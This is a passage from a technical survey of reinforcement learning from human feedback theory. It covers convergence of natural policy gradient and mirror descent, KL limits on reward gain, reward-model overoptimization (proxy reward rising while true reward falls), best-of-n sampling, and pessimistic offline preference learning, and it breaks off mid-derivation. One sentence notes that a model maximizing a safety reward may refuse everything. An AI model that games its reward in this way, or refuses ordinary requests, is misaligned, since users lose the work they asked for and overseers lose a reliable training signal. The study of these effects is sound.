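Natural policy gradient prevents responses from getting small gradients just because they are rare. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the logits changes the policy's distribution. For a softmax policy, this cancels the factor $\pi(y)$. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that the reference policy has an average reward of 0.055 and assigns probability 0.01 to a good answer with reward 1. The plain gradient for that answer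 is about 0.009, and the natural gradient is 0.945.

In *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) prove that the largest error in any log-probability after $t$ steps is at most $2(1-\eta\beta)^t$ times its initial value, where $\eta\le 1/\beta$ is their step size. This factor does not depend on the number of responses or the smallest probability. When $\eta=1/\beta$, a single step reaches the optimum.

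They also allow for errors in the estimated rewards. If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, convergence continues at the same rate until it reaches an error floor. In the single-response case, their theorem puts the floor for log-probabilities at $4\delta/\beta$, so a weaker penalty requires more accurate reward estimates. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, a probability could end up wrong by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$.

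### The regularized mirror-descent update

Mirror descent leads to the same method by another route. Each update maximizes reward minus two penalties, one for leaving the reference and one for leaving the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac1s\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big\}.$$

A larger step size $s$ weakens the second penalty. Collecting the logarithms turns the expression into

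$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[r+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac1s\log\pi_t\Big]-\Big(\beta+\frac1s\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi].$$

This is an entropy-regularized objective with weight $\beta+1/s$, so its maximizer is proportional to the exponential of the first bracket divided by that weight:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\Big[\pi_t(y)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{s\beta}\;e^{s\,r(y)}\Big]^{1/(1+s\beta)}.$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the last two factors in the bracket are proportional to $(\pi^*)^{s\beta}$. Substituting this and dividing by $\pi^*$ gives

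$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}=\frac{1}{1+s\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi^*(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

The constant comes from normalization and is the same for all responses. It cancels in the log-odds of two responses, so each step multiplies the log-odds error by exactly $1/(1+s\beta)$. It remains in single log-probabilities, which explains the extra factor of 2 in the bound of Cen and colleagues. Their step size corresponds to $\eta=s/(1+s\beta)$.

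With $s=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, the error halves at every step. The table starts from the reference policy in the previous section's example, where poor, fair and good answers have rewards 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Step | Poor | Fair | Good | Error in log-odds, good vs poor | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.491 |
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.426 | 5 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.168 | 0.793 | 2.5 | 0.014 |
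| 3 | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.887 | 1.25 | 0.002 |
| Optimum | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee for plain gradient ascent is far weaker. Near the optimum, the smallest probability is 0.0038, so with the same $s$ and $\beta$ the bound guarantees that the error halves within about 180 steps.

When training starts at the reference, each policy along the way is itself a regularized optimum for a larger beta. Applying the update $t$ times gives

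$$\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta_t},\qquad \beta_t=\frac{\beta}{1-(1+s\beta)^{-t}}.$$

In the table, the policy after one step is the optimum for $\beta=0.2$. With no penalty, the policy after $t$ steps is the optimum for $\beta=1/(st)$. Stopping early is therefore equivalent to penalizing more strongly for exact mirror descent on a single prompt. Training with sampled responses and a neural network doesn't necessarily follow this path.

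### Several decisions and estimated values

If each token counts as a separate action, the learner must also know how much reward to expect after it. The general theory uses a discount factor $\gamma<1$, which gives later rewards less weight. Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, proves linear convergence for strongly convex regularizers, including a KL penalty toward the initial policy. Lan also shows that such a regularizer reduces the number of samples needed from order $1/\epsilon^2$ to order $1/(\beta\epsilon)$, ignoring other factors. Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extend linear convergence to regularizers that aren't strongly convex. Up to logarithmic factors, their method needs at most an order of

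$$\frac{1+s\beta}{s\beta(1-\gamma)}\,\log\frac1\epsilon$$

updates, for any step size. With $\gamma=0$, this agrees with the contraction derived above. Their error floor also stays bounded as the step size shrinks, whereas that of Cen and colleagues can grow without limit in problems with several decisions.

These theorems assume that the learner evaluates each policy accurately before changing it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates*, drop this requirement. Their learner keeps a running estimate of future rewards and refines it only once per policy update, using a temporal-difference (TD) step, which moves the estimate toward the next reward plus the estimated value of what follows. If the TD steps are exact, convergence is still linear for any constant step size. With data from a single run of another policy, the learner needs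 about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\sigma\,\epsilon}$$

observed transitions, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the expected gap down to $\epsilon$. Here $\sigma$ is the long-run frequency of the state–action pair that the other policy visits least.

Convergence of the value doesn't always imply convergence of the policy. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is unique, and the policy converges to it as the value gap shrinks. Without a penalty, several policies may be optimal, and training could in principle drift among them. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, rule out such drift for unregularized mirror descent with any constant step size and a broad class of distance measures. With KL as the distance, the policy eventually converges geometrically, at a rate close to $e^{-s\Delta t}$, where $\Delta$ is now the margin in long-run value between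 optimal and other actions. So natural gradients converge geometrically near the end even without a penalty, but adding one makes the rate independent of $\Delta$, which can be tiny.

### Why this says little about language models

A tabular policy has one logit per response and learns each response separately. When several responses are equally good, the Łojasiewicz inequality of Mei and colleagues uses their total probability divided by the square root of their number. If a question has $10^{20}$ correct phrasings, the lower bound on the gradient's size is smaller by a factor of $10^{10}$. A neural network can learn many phrasings together, though it may also raise the probability of wrong answers that resemble them. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves linear convergence, up to an approximation error, for policies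 whose logits are linear in a set of features, under further conditions on the features and on coverage. This setting is still far from a neural network whose features change during training.

The constants also make these bounds useless for long responses. With $10^{470}$ possible responses, the bound for plain gradient ascent from a uniform start is uninformative until about $5\times10^{940}$ steps. Starting from a pretrained model helps greatly, but even if the best response never falls below a probability of one in a million, guaranteeing a shortfall of 0.01 takes $5\times10^{14}$ steps. For the penalized objective, the guarantee depends on the smallest response probability, so pretraining can make it worse. That probability is at most $10^{-470}$, and a good model makes nonsense even less likely than a uniform one does. These are upper bounds, so actual training may be much faster. But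 Cen and colleagues cite a construction by Li and co-workers in which softmax policy gradient takes time exponential in the number of states and the horizon, and exponential slowdown can occur even when the starting policy covers good responses well.

Natural policy gradient avoids these constants only because the theorem assumes access to the reward of every response. In practice, a learner has only the rewards of the responses it has sampled, and it almost never samples very rare ones. The bound by Chen and colleagues counts samples, but the same difficulty returns because the bound depends on $\sigma$. At the token level, there are at least $10^{470}$ pairs of partial response and next token, so $\sigma$ is at most $10^{-470}$.

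## How much reward a KL distance can buy (2022–2024)

A policy's KL divergence from the reference limits how much its expected reward can rise, whatever algorithm trained it. When the reward has no heavy tails, the limit grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the limit takes four times the divergence. This square-root relationship had already appeared in experiments on reward models in 2022.

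### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy is optimized for proxy reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. The first method, best-of-n sampling, draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The second method was reinforcement learning (RL) with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, mostly without a KL penalty.

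With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, Gao and colleagues fitted the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and the RL curve at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. For RL, one value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, while $b$ fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy could tolerate more optimization before gold reward declined.

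The best-of-n curve has stronger support than the RL curve. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats of KL, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They chose the RL curve because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, and they concede it probably fails near zero KL, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given KL distance, a penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. A KL penalty and early stopping are equivalent under exact mirror descent, but the equivalence didn't fully hold here because the penalty raised the proxy reward.

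Later measurements support the general shape more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL curve to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4 win rates instead of gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the logarithm may not be essential.

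Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward achievable with a proxy grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-n, this form explained 99.2% of the variance and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. Growth is clearly very slow, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. They also only selected or reweighted sampled responses, without training a policy, so the experiment doesn't test the RL curve.

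### Where the square root comes from

The limit follows from the exact optimum. No policy's regularized objective can exceed $\beta\log Z$. For one prompt, with $\bar r$ now denoting the reference policy's average reward, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\bar r\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(r-\bar r)/\beta}\big].$$

This is a case of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which expresses the KL divergence as the maximum of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^f]$ over all functions $f$. The inequality holds for every positive $\beta$, so we can choose the $\beta$ that makes it tightest, regardless of the penalty used in training.

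A reward is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\sigma^2$ if

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda(r-\bar r)}\big]\le\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}\quad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

Roughly, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Setting $\lambda=1/\beta$ bounds the gain by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. This is smallest at $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which gives

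$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\bar r\;\le\;\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives this bound and stresses that a better algorithm can't beat it. A larger gain would require a reference policy whose rewards have heavier tails. If rewards are exactly normal, the regularized optimum attains the bound, with a mean reward $\sigma^2/\beta$ above the reference policy's at a KL of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$.

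Every bounded reward is sub-Gaussian, with a variance proxy of at most a quarter of the squared range. For pass/fail rewards, the resulting bound on the reward gain can be tight or very loose. Raising a pass rate from 50% to 60% requires a KL of at least 0.020, at which the bound is 10.03 percentage points. Raising it from 1% to 11%, also a 10-point gain, requires a KL of at least 0.169, at which the bound is 29 points.

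### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues, like others before them, took the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling to be exactly

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. Mroueh extends the result with an argument that has a simple picture. Arrange the responses from lowest to highest reward along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its reference probability. A uniformly random point then picks a response exactly as the reference does, and the highest of $n$ such points picks the best-of-n response. The highest point has density $nu^{n-1}$, so its KL divergence from a uniform point is

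$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Mapping each point to its response discards the point's exact position within its segment. By the data-processing inequality, discarding information can't increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two policies is at most this value.

The formula is exact, for example, when rewards are continuous and have no ties. A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so for $n\ge2$ the formula is always too high. If no response has probability above $\delta$, the excess is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is negligible for long, varied answers and moderate $n$.

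For short answers the error can be large. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, where two equally likely responses have rewards 0 and 1, best-of-10 has a true KL of 0.685, while the formula gives 1.403. The formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases, even though the true KL never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.693$. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they found the formula loose even at about 20 samples on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" They propose an estimate based on the reference probability of the returned response, which followed the true KL closely in their examples. Published plots that use the formula therefore understate how much reward best-of-n achieves for its KL, and Gao and colleagues' plots may overstate the KL of best-of-n.

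### Uniform rewards as a worked example

Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. Any reward without ties can be made uniform by replacing it with its percentile among the reference policy's responses. A policy's average percentile is then its win rate, the probability that its response beats one from the reference policy.

The reference's mean is 1/2. The variance proxy is 1/12, because

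$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(r-1/2)}\big]=\frac{\sinh(\lambda/2)}{\lambda/2}\le e^{\lambda^2/24}.$$

So the square-root bound limits the mean reward to at most $1/2+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/6}$. Best-of-n reaches $n/(n+1)$, the expected maximum of $n$ uniform draws. The table also gives the mean reward of the regularized optimum, with beta chosen to match best-of-n's KL.

| $n$ | KL | Best-of-n mean | Optimum's mean at the same KL | Square-root bound |
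|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 | 0.679 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.948 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 1.053 |

At $n=4$ the bound is 0.826, close to the 0.8 that best-of-4 reaches. At $n=16$ it exceeds 1, the highest possible reward, so it gives no information. With the general variance proxy of 1/4 for rewards in this range, the bound would already be useless at $n=4$, where it would be 1.06. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n's win rate is at most $n/(n+1)$ for any reward. Ties and repeated responses lower the win rate.

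### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

In the table, best-of-n almost matches the reward of the best policy at the same KL. For continuous rewards, best-of-n multiplies the reference density by $nF(r)^{n-1}$, where $F(r)$ is the probability that a reference response has reward at most $r$. The regularized optimum multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The two policies are therefore identical exactly when $F(r)^{n-1}$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) state as a theorem in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. This condition requires the shortfall from the highest reward to follow an exponential distribution with mean $\beta(n-1)$.

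Other rewards give only approximate agreement. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, consider responses of $m$ independent tokens whose rewards add up. They give the optimum a KL budget of $m\delta$ and let best-of-n draw $n=e^{m\delta}$ samples, so that both satisfy the same limit. As $m$ grows, the token frequencies in best-of-n responses approach those of the optimum, and so the average rewards per token agree. By the gap identity, a policy within the same KL budget whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum's has a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon/\beta$ from it. The conclusion is

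$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}\,\|\,\pi^*\big)=0.$$

This result concerns KL per token. The total divergence could still grow, for instance like $\sqrt m$, so the theorem doesn't prove that the two distributions over whole responses become the same. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result from independent tokens, which are a poor model of text, to tokens that form a Markov chain, with rewards that depend on neighbouring states. The total reward must still be a sum of these local terms, which excludes a grade for the whole answer.

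Best-of-n may be nearly optimal in its use of KL, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with response length when the KL per token is fixed. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 samples and a 200-token response needs about 485 million, far too many to be practical.

Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to reach the point where gold reward began to fall. The exact optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, so this finding reflects how far the trained policies were from that optimum. They note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL without increasing reward, and they advise against using KL alone to compare how much different algorithms have optimized.

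### From proxy reward to true reward

The square-root bound applies to any reward that is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. If the true reward $r^*$ meets this condition, applying the bound to both $r^*$ and $-r^*$ shows that training on any proxy can raise or lower the average true reward by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Such guarantees can fail when rewards or errors are heavy-tailed.

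If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian, this limit also means that the fitted curves for gold reward can't hold at every KL distance. The best-of-n curve eventually falls in proportion to KL, and the RL curve falls like $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}\,\log\mathrm{KL}$, both faster than the limit allows. Gao and colleagues therefore aren't justified in extrapolating these curves to an unlimited loss in this case.

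If the proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every response, Mroueh shows that best-of-n's gain in true reward exceeds its proxy gain by at most

$$2\varepsilon\big(n^{-1/(n-1)}-n^{-n/(n-1)}\big).$$

The bracket bounds how much best-of-n can change the probability of any event. By the same argument, the true gain is at most the correction below the proxy gain. In the uniform example with $n=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the proxy gain is 0.3 and the correction is 0.094, so the true gain lies between about 0.21 and 0.39. Since the correction never exceeds $2\varepsilon$, a proxy with small errors everywhere can't cause a large drop in true reward. Best-of-n can cause such a drop only if the proxy has large errors on responses that optimization makes more likely.

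For the regularized optimum, Mroueh assumes that the proxy's overestimation grows at least in proportion to KL. The true gain is then at most

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{r^*}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\hat r}$ and $\pi_{r^*}$ are the optima for the proxy and the true reward, and $c$ is the assumed rate of overestimation. This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, and Mroueh offers it as an explanation. But the assumption already contains most of the conclusion, the two KL terms refer to different policies, and the result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't predict where the peak lies.

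Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from the amount of data instead. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons can then gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\,\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the highest of $2M$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{\log M}$. The recommended KL budget is about $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats. In practice $p is unknown, and the independence assumption means that a comparison gives no information about similar responses. Real reward models generalize between responses, so the formula is more useful for showing how the budget should grow with $M$ than for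 setting its size.

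## Pessimism with a fixed dataset (2023–2024)

A reward model fitted to a fixed dataset can badly overrate responses that the data hardly cover, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward will produce those responses. Pessimistic methods avoid this by scoring each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. In 2023, theorists proved that such methods can find a good policy from human comparisons even if the data cover only the responses that a good policy gives.

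### Learning the reward by maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The $d$ features $\phi$ are known and fixed, for example the output of a pretrained model's second-to-last layer. For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model then minimizes

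$$\ell(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma(\theta\cdot z_i).$$

The theorem measures the error of the estimate $\hat\theta$ in the data's covariance norm,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot z_i\big)^2},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top.$$

This is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of the pairs that people compared. If rewards never differ by more than $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this error is at most a constant times

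$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \kappa=2+e^{R}+e^{-R}.$$

(The theorem as printed has only half the reward range in the exponent, but the proof uses the full range.)

The proof compares the gradient and the curvature of $\ell$ at the true parameter. The gradient there is noise with mean zero, and averaging $n$ comparisons shrinks it to order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The curvature in a direction $v$ is the average of $\sigma'(\theta\cdot z_i)(v\cdot z_i)^2$, and the derivative $\sigma'$ of the logistic function is at least $1/\kappa$ over the allowed range. At a distance $D$ from the true parameter, the curvature therefore raises the loss by at least about $D^2/\kappa$, while the noise can lower it by at most about $D\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss at the estimate is no higher than at the true parameter, so $D$ is at most of order $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$.

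Labelers often rank several responses at once, and developers commonly split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate from these pairs also converges, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives an estimate with lower variance in large samples. In their simulations, this advantage was larger with 9 responses per ranking than with 4.

### Where the exponential factor comes from

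The factor $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the reward range because the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends. Suppose people compare the same two responses $n$ times, and the rewards differ by $\Delta$. The share of people who prefer the better one has variance $p(1-p)/n$, where $p=\sigma(\Delta)$. For the logistic function, $p(1-p)$ is also the slope $\sigma'(\Delta)$. Converting an error in this share into an error in reward means dividing by the slope, so the estimated reward difference has a variance of about

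$$\frac{\sigma'(\Delta)}{n\,\sigma'(\Delta)^2}=\frac{1}{n\,\sigma'(\Delta)}=\frac{2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}}{n}.$$

| Reward difference | Share preferring the better response | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 509 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2,214 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,042 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

When two responses differ in reward by 10, a few comparisons are enough to show which is better. The precise difference matters when two good responses have each been compared only with a bad one. Suppose the good responses have rewards 10 and 9, and the bad one has reward 0. Estimating the difference between the good responses with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 120,000 comparisons of each with the bad response, because all the information comes from the rare comparisons that a good response loses, about 5 for the better one and 15 for the other.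 Comparing the two good responses directly takes about 20 comparisons. A learner with a fixed dataset can't collect those comparisons, whereas later online methods remove the exponential factor by choosing what to compare.

The bound of Zhu and colleagues implies a sample size proportional to $\kappa^2$, although the variance above grows only in proportion to $\kappa$. Their proof bounds the noise in each comparison by a constant, but the noise also shrinks as preferences become one-sided. Standard large-sample theory gives a sample size proportional to $\kappa$. With a reward range of 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000 and $\kappa^2$ is nearly 500 million.

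### An accurate estimate and a bad policy

A small error in the covariance norm doesn't ensure a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has one prompt and four responses. The responses have features A = (1, 1, 0), B = (1, 0, 0), C = (0, 0, 0) and D = (0, 1, 0). The true parameter is (−1, 0.1, 0.9), which gives rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so D is best. People compare A with B $n-1$ times but B with C once.

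The many comparisons of A with B determine the second parameter accurately. Only the single comparison of B with C gives information about the first, and with probability 27% the worse response, B, wins it. Maximum likelihood then makes the first parameter as large as the model class permits, about 1.36 instead of −1, so A appears to be the best response. A policy that follows this estimate earns 1 unit less reward than D. The expected loss from following the maximum likelihood estimate stays above 0.1 no matter how often people compare A with B.

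The mistake has little effect on the error in the covariance norm because it concerns only one of the $n$ pairs. An error of 2.36 in the first parameter contributes only $2.36/\sqrt n$, or 0.024 when $n=10{,}000$. The estimate therefore converges in this norm even though its most important prediction has the wrong sign.

A KL penalty alone does not fix this. With a uniform reference and beta = 1, the regularized optimum for the mistaken reward puts 80% of its probability on A and B, while the optimum for the true reward puts 27% there. Under the true reward, the first policy's regularized objective is 0.60 lower than the second's, and more comparisons of A with B do not reduce this gap.

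### Choosing by a lower estimate

The pessimistic estimator of Zhu and colleagues considers every parameter within a confidence radius $f$ of $\hat\theta$ in the covariance norm, and gives each policy its lowest value over that set. Let $\phi(\pi)$ be the average features of the policy's responses and $v$ a fixed reference vector. The lowest value then has a closed form,

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot(\phi(\pi)-v)-f\,\|\phi(\pi)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

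The penalty is large when the policy differs from $v$ in a direction that the comparisons rarely tested. Continuing the example with $n=10{,}000$, $v$ equal to the features of C, and a radius of 0.03 (just above the actual error of 0.024) gives these values after the unlucky comparison:

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Penalty | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
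| B | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The estimator now picks D, the correct answer. The dataset has no comparisons involving D, but under the linear model D differs from C exactly as A differs from B.

The general proof is short. If the confidence set contains the truth, the chosen policy's actual value is at least its lower estimate. That lower estimate is at least the optimal policy's, because the method chose the policy with the highest one. The loss is therefore at most the optimal policy's true value minus its lower estimate, which is of order

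$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\|\phi(\pi^*)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The last factor is a form of single-policy concentrability. Errors about all other policies do not enter the bound because pessimism can only underestimate the value of those policies. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage, so no method can do much better in the worst case.

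The vector $v$ is necessary because comparisons give only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the feature vector that appears most often in the data. This fails in their counterexample, where that vector belongs to B. A then has a pessimistic estimate of 0.07 and D has −4.26, so the method picks A. The theorem still holds, but its coverage factor is now about $\sqrt n$, so the bound doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. A pessimistic method favors the response it starts from unless there is strong enough evidence that another is better, so a poor starting point can lead to a poor choice.

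### General reward classes

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to reward functions of any form. Their confidence set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a threshold of the best one. The method then selects the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution $\mu$:

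$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\text{confidence set}}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]\Big).$$

The algorithm needs on the order of $C^2\kappa^2\log N/\epsilon^2$ comparisons to come within $\epsilon$ of a target policy, where $\log N$ measures the size of the reward class. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all reward functions in the class, of the error in the target policy's advantage over $\mu$ to the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. For linear rewards, this bound matches the result of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. $C$ is zero when the target is $\mu$ itself, so choosing $\mu$ to be the distribution of responses in the data ensures, with high probability, a policy at least as good as the data.

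Zhan and colleagues also show that when people judge whole responses, the data must cover whole responses. Good coverage of each step isn't enough, even if the reward is a sum over steps. In some problems, a probability ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps becomes a ratio of about a million for the whole sequence, and no algorithm can avoid depending on the larger ratio.

### Pessimism for the regularized objective

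These guarantees concern expected reward alone, which a policy can maximize by always giving one answer. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is the wrong measure for language models, which also need variety and fidelity to their training. For instance, a model that maximizes a safety reward may refuse to answer anything. The paper therefore measures success by the regularized objective, which practitioners already used in training. Its $\eta$ is beta.

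Their offline method replaces the estimated reward with a conservative one and then solves the regularized problem. The gap identity gives a guarantee of this kind in a few lines. Suppose a lower estimate $\underline r$ satisfies $\underline r\le r^*\le\underline r+2b$, where $b(x,y)$ is the uncertainty about a response. Let $\hat\pi$ be the regularized optimum for $\underline r$. Its objective under $r^*$ is at least its objective under $\underline r$, which exceeds that of $\pi^*$ under $\underline r$ by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$, averaged over prompts. Hence

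$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big].$$

Only the uncertainty on the optimal policy's responses matters. With linear rewards, $b$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ times a coverage factor, so reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, the rate that Zhao and colleagues attribute to Xiong and colleagues. Halving the gap takes four times the data, as it does without a KL penalty. The penalty gives no statistical benefit here because the analysis drops the last term. Later pessimistic methods use the penalty's curvature to reach a rate of $1/\epsilon$.

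### From confidence sets to a training loss

Finding the best policy against the worst reward in a confidence set is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the hard limit on the likelihood with a penalty for fitting the data badly. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) builds its objective this way. With a baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ and a weight $\alpha$, it seeks

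$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]\Big)+\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

The minimization lowers the policy's apparent advantage as far as it can without raising the misfit $\ell(r)$ too much. Lowering a high reward that many comparisons support would contradict those comparisons, so most of that reward remains. The minimization removes high rewards that rest on little evidence, because doing so raises $\ell(r)$ only slightly.

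Swapping the maximum and the minimum turns this into an ordinary loss. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the regularized optimum $\pi_r$, with value $\beta\log Z$. Reading the reward off the policy, as DPO does, gives

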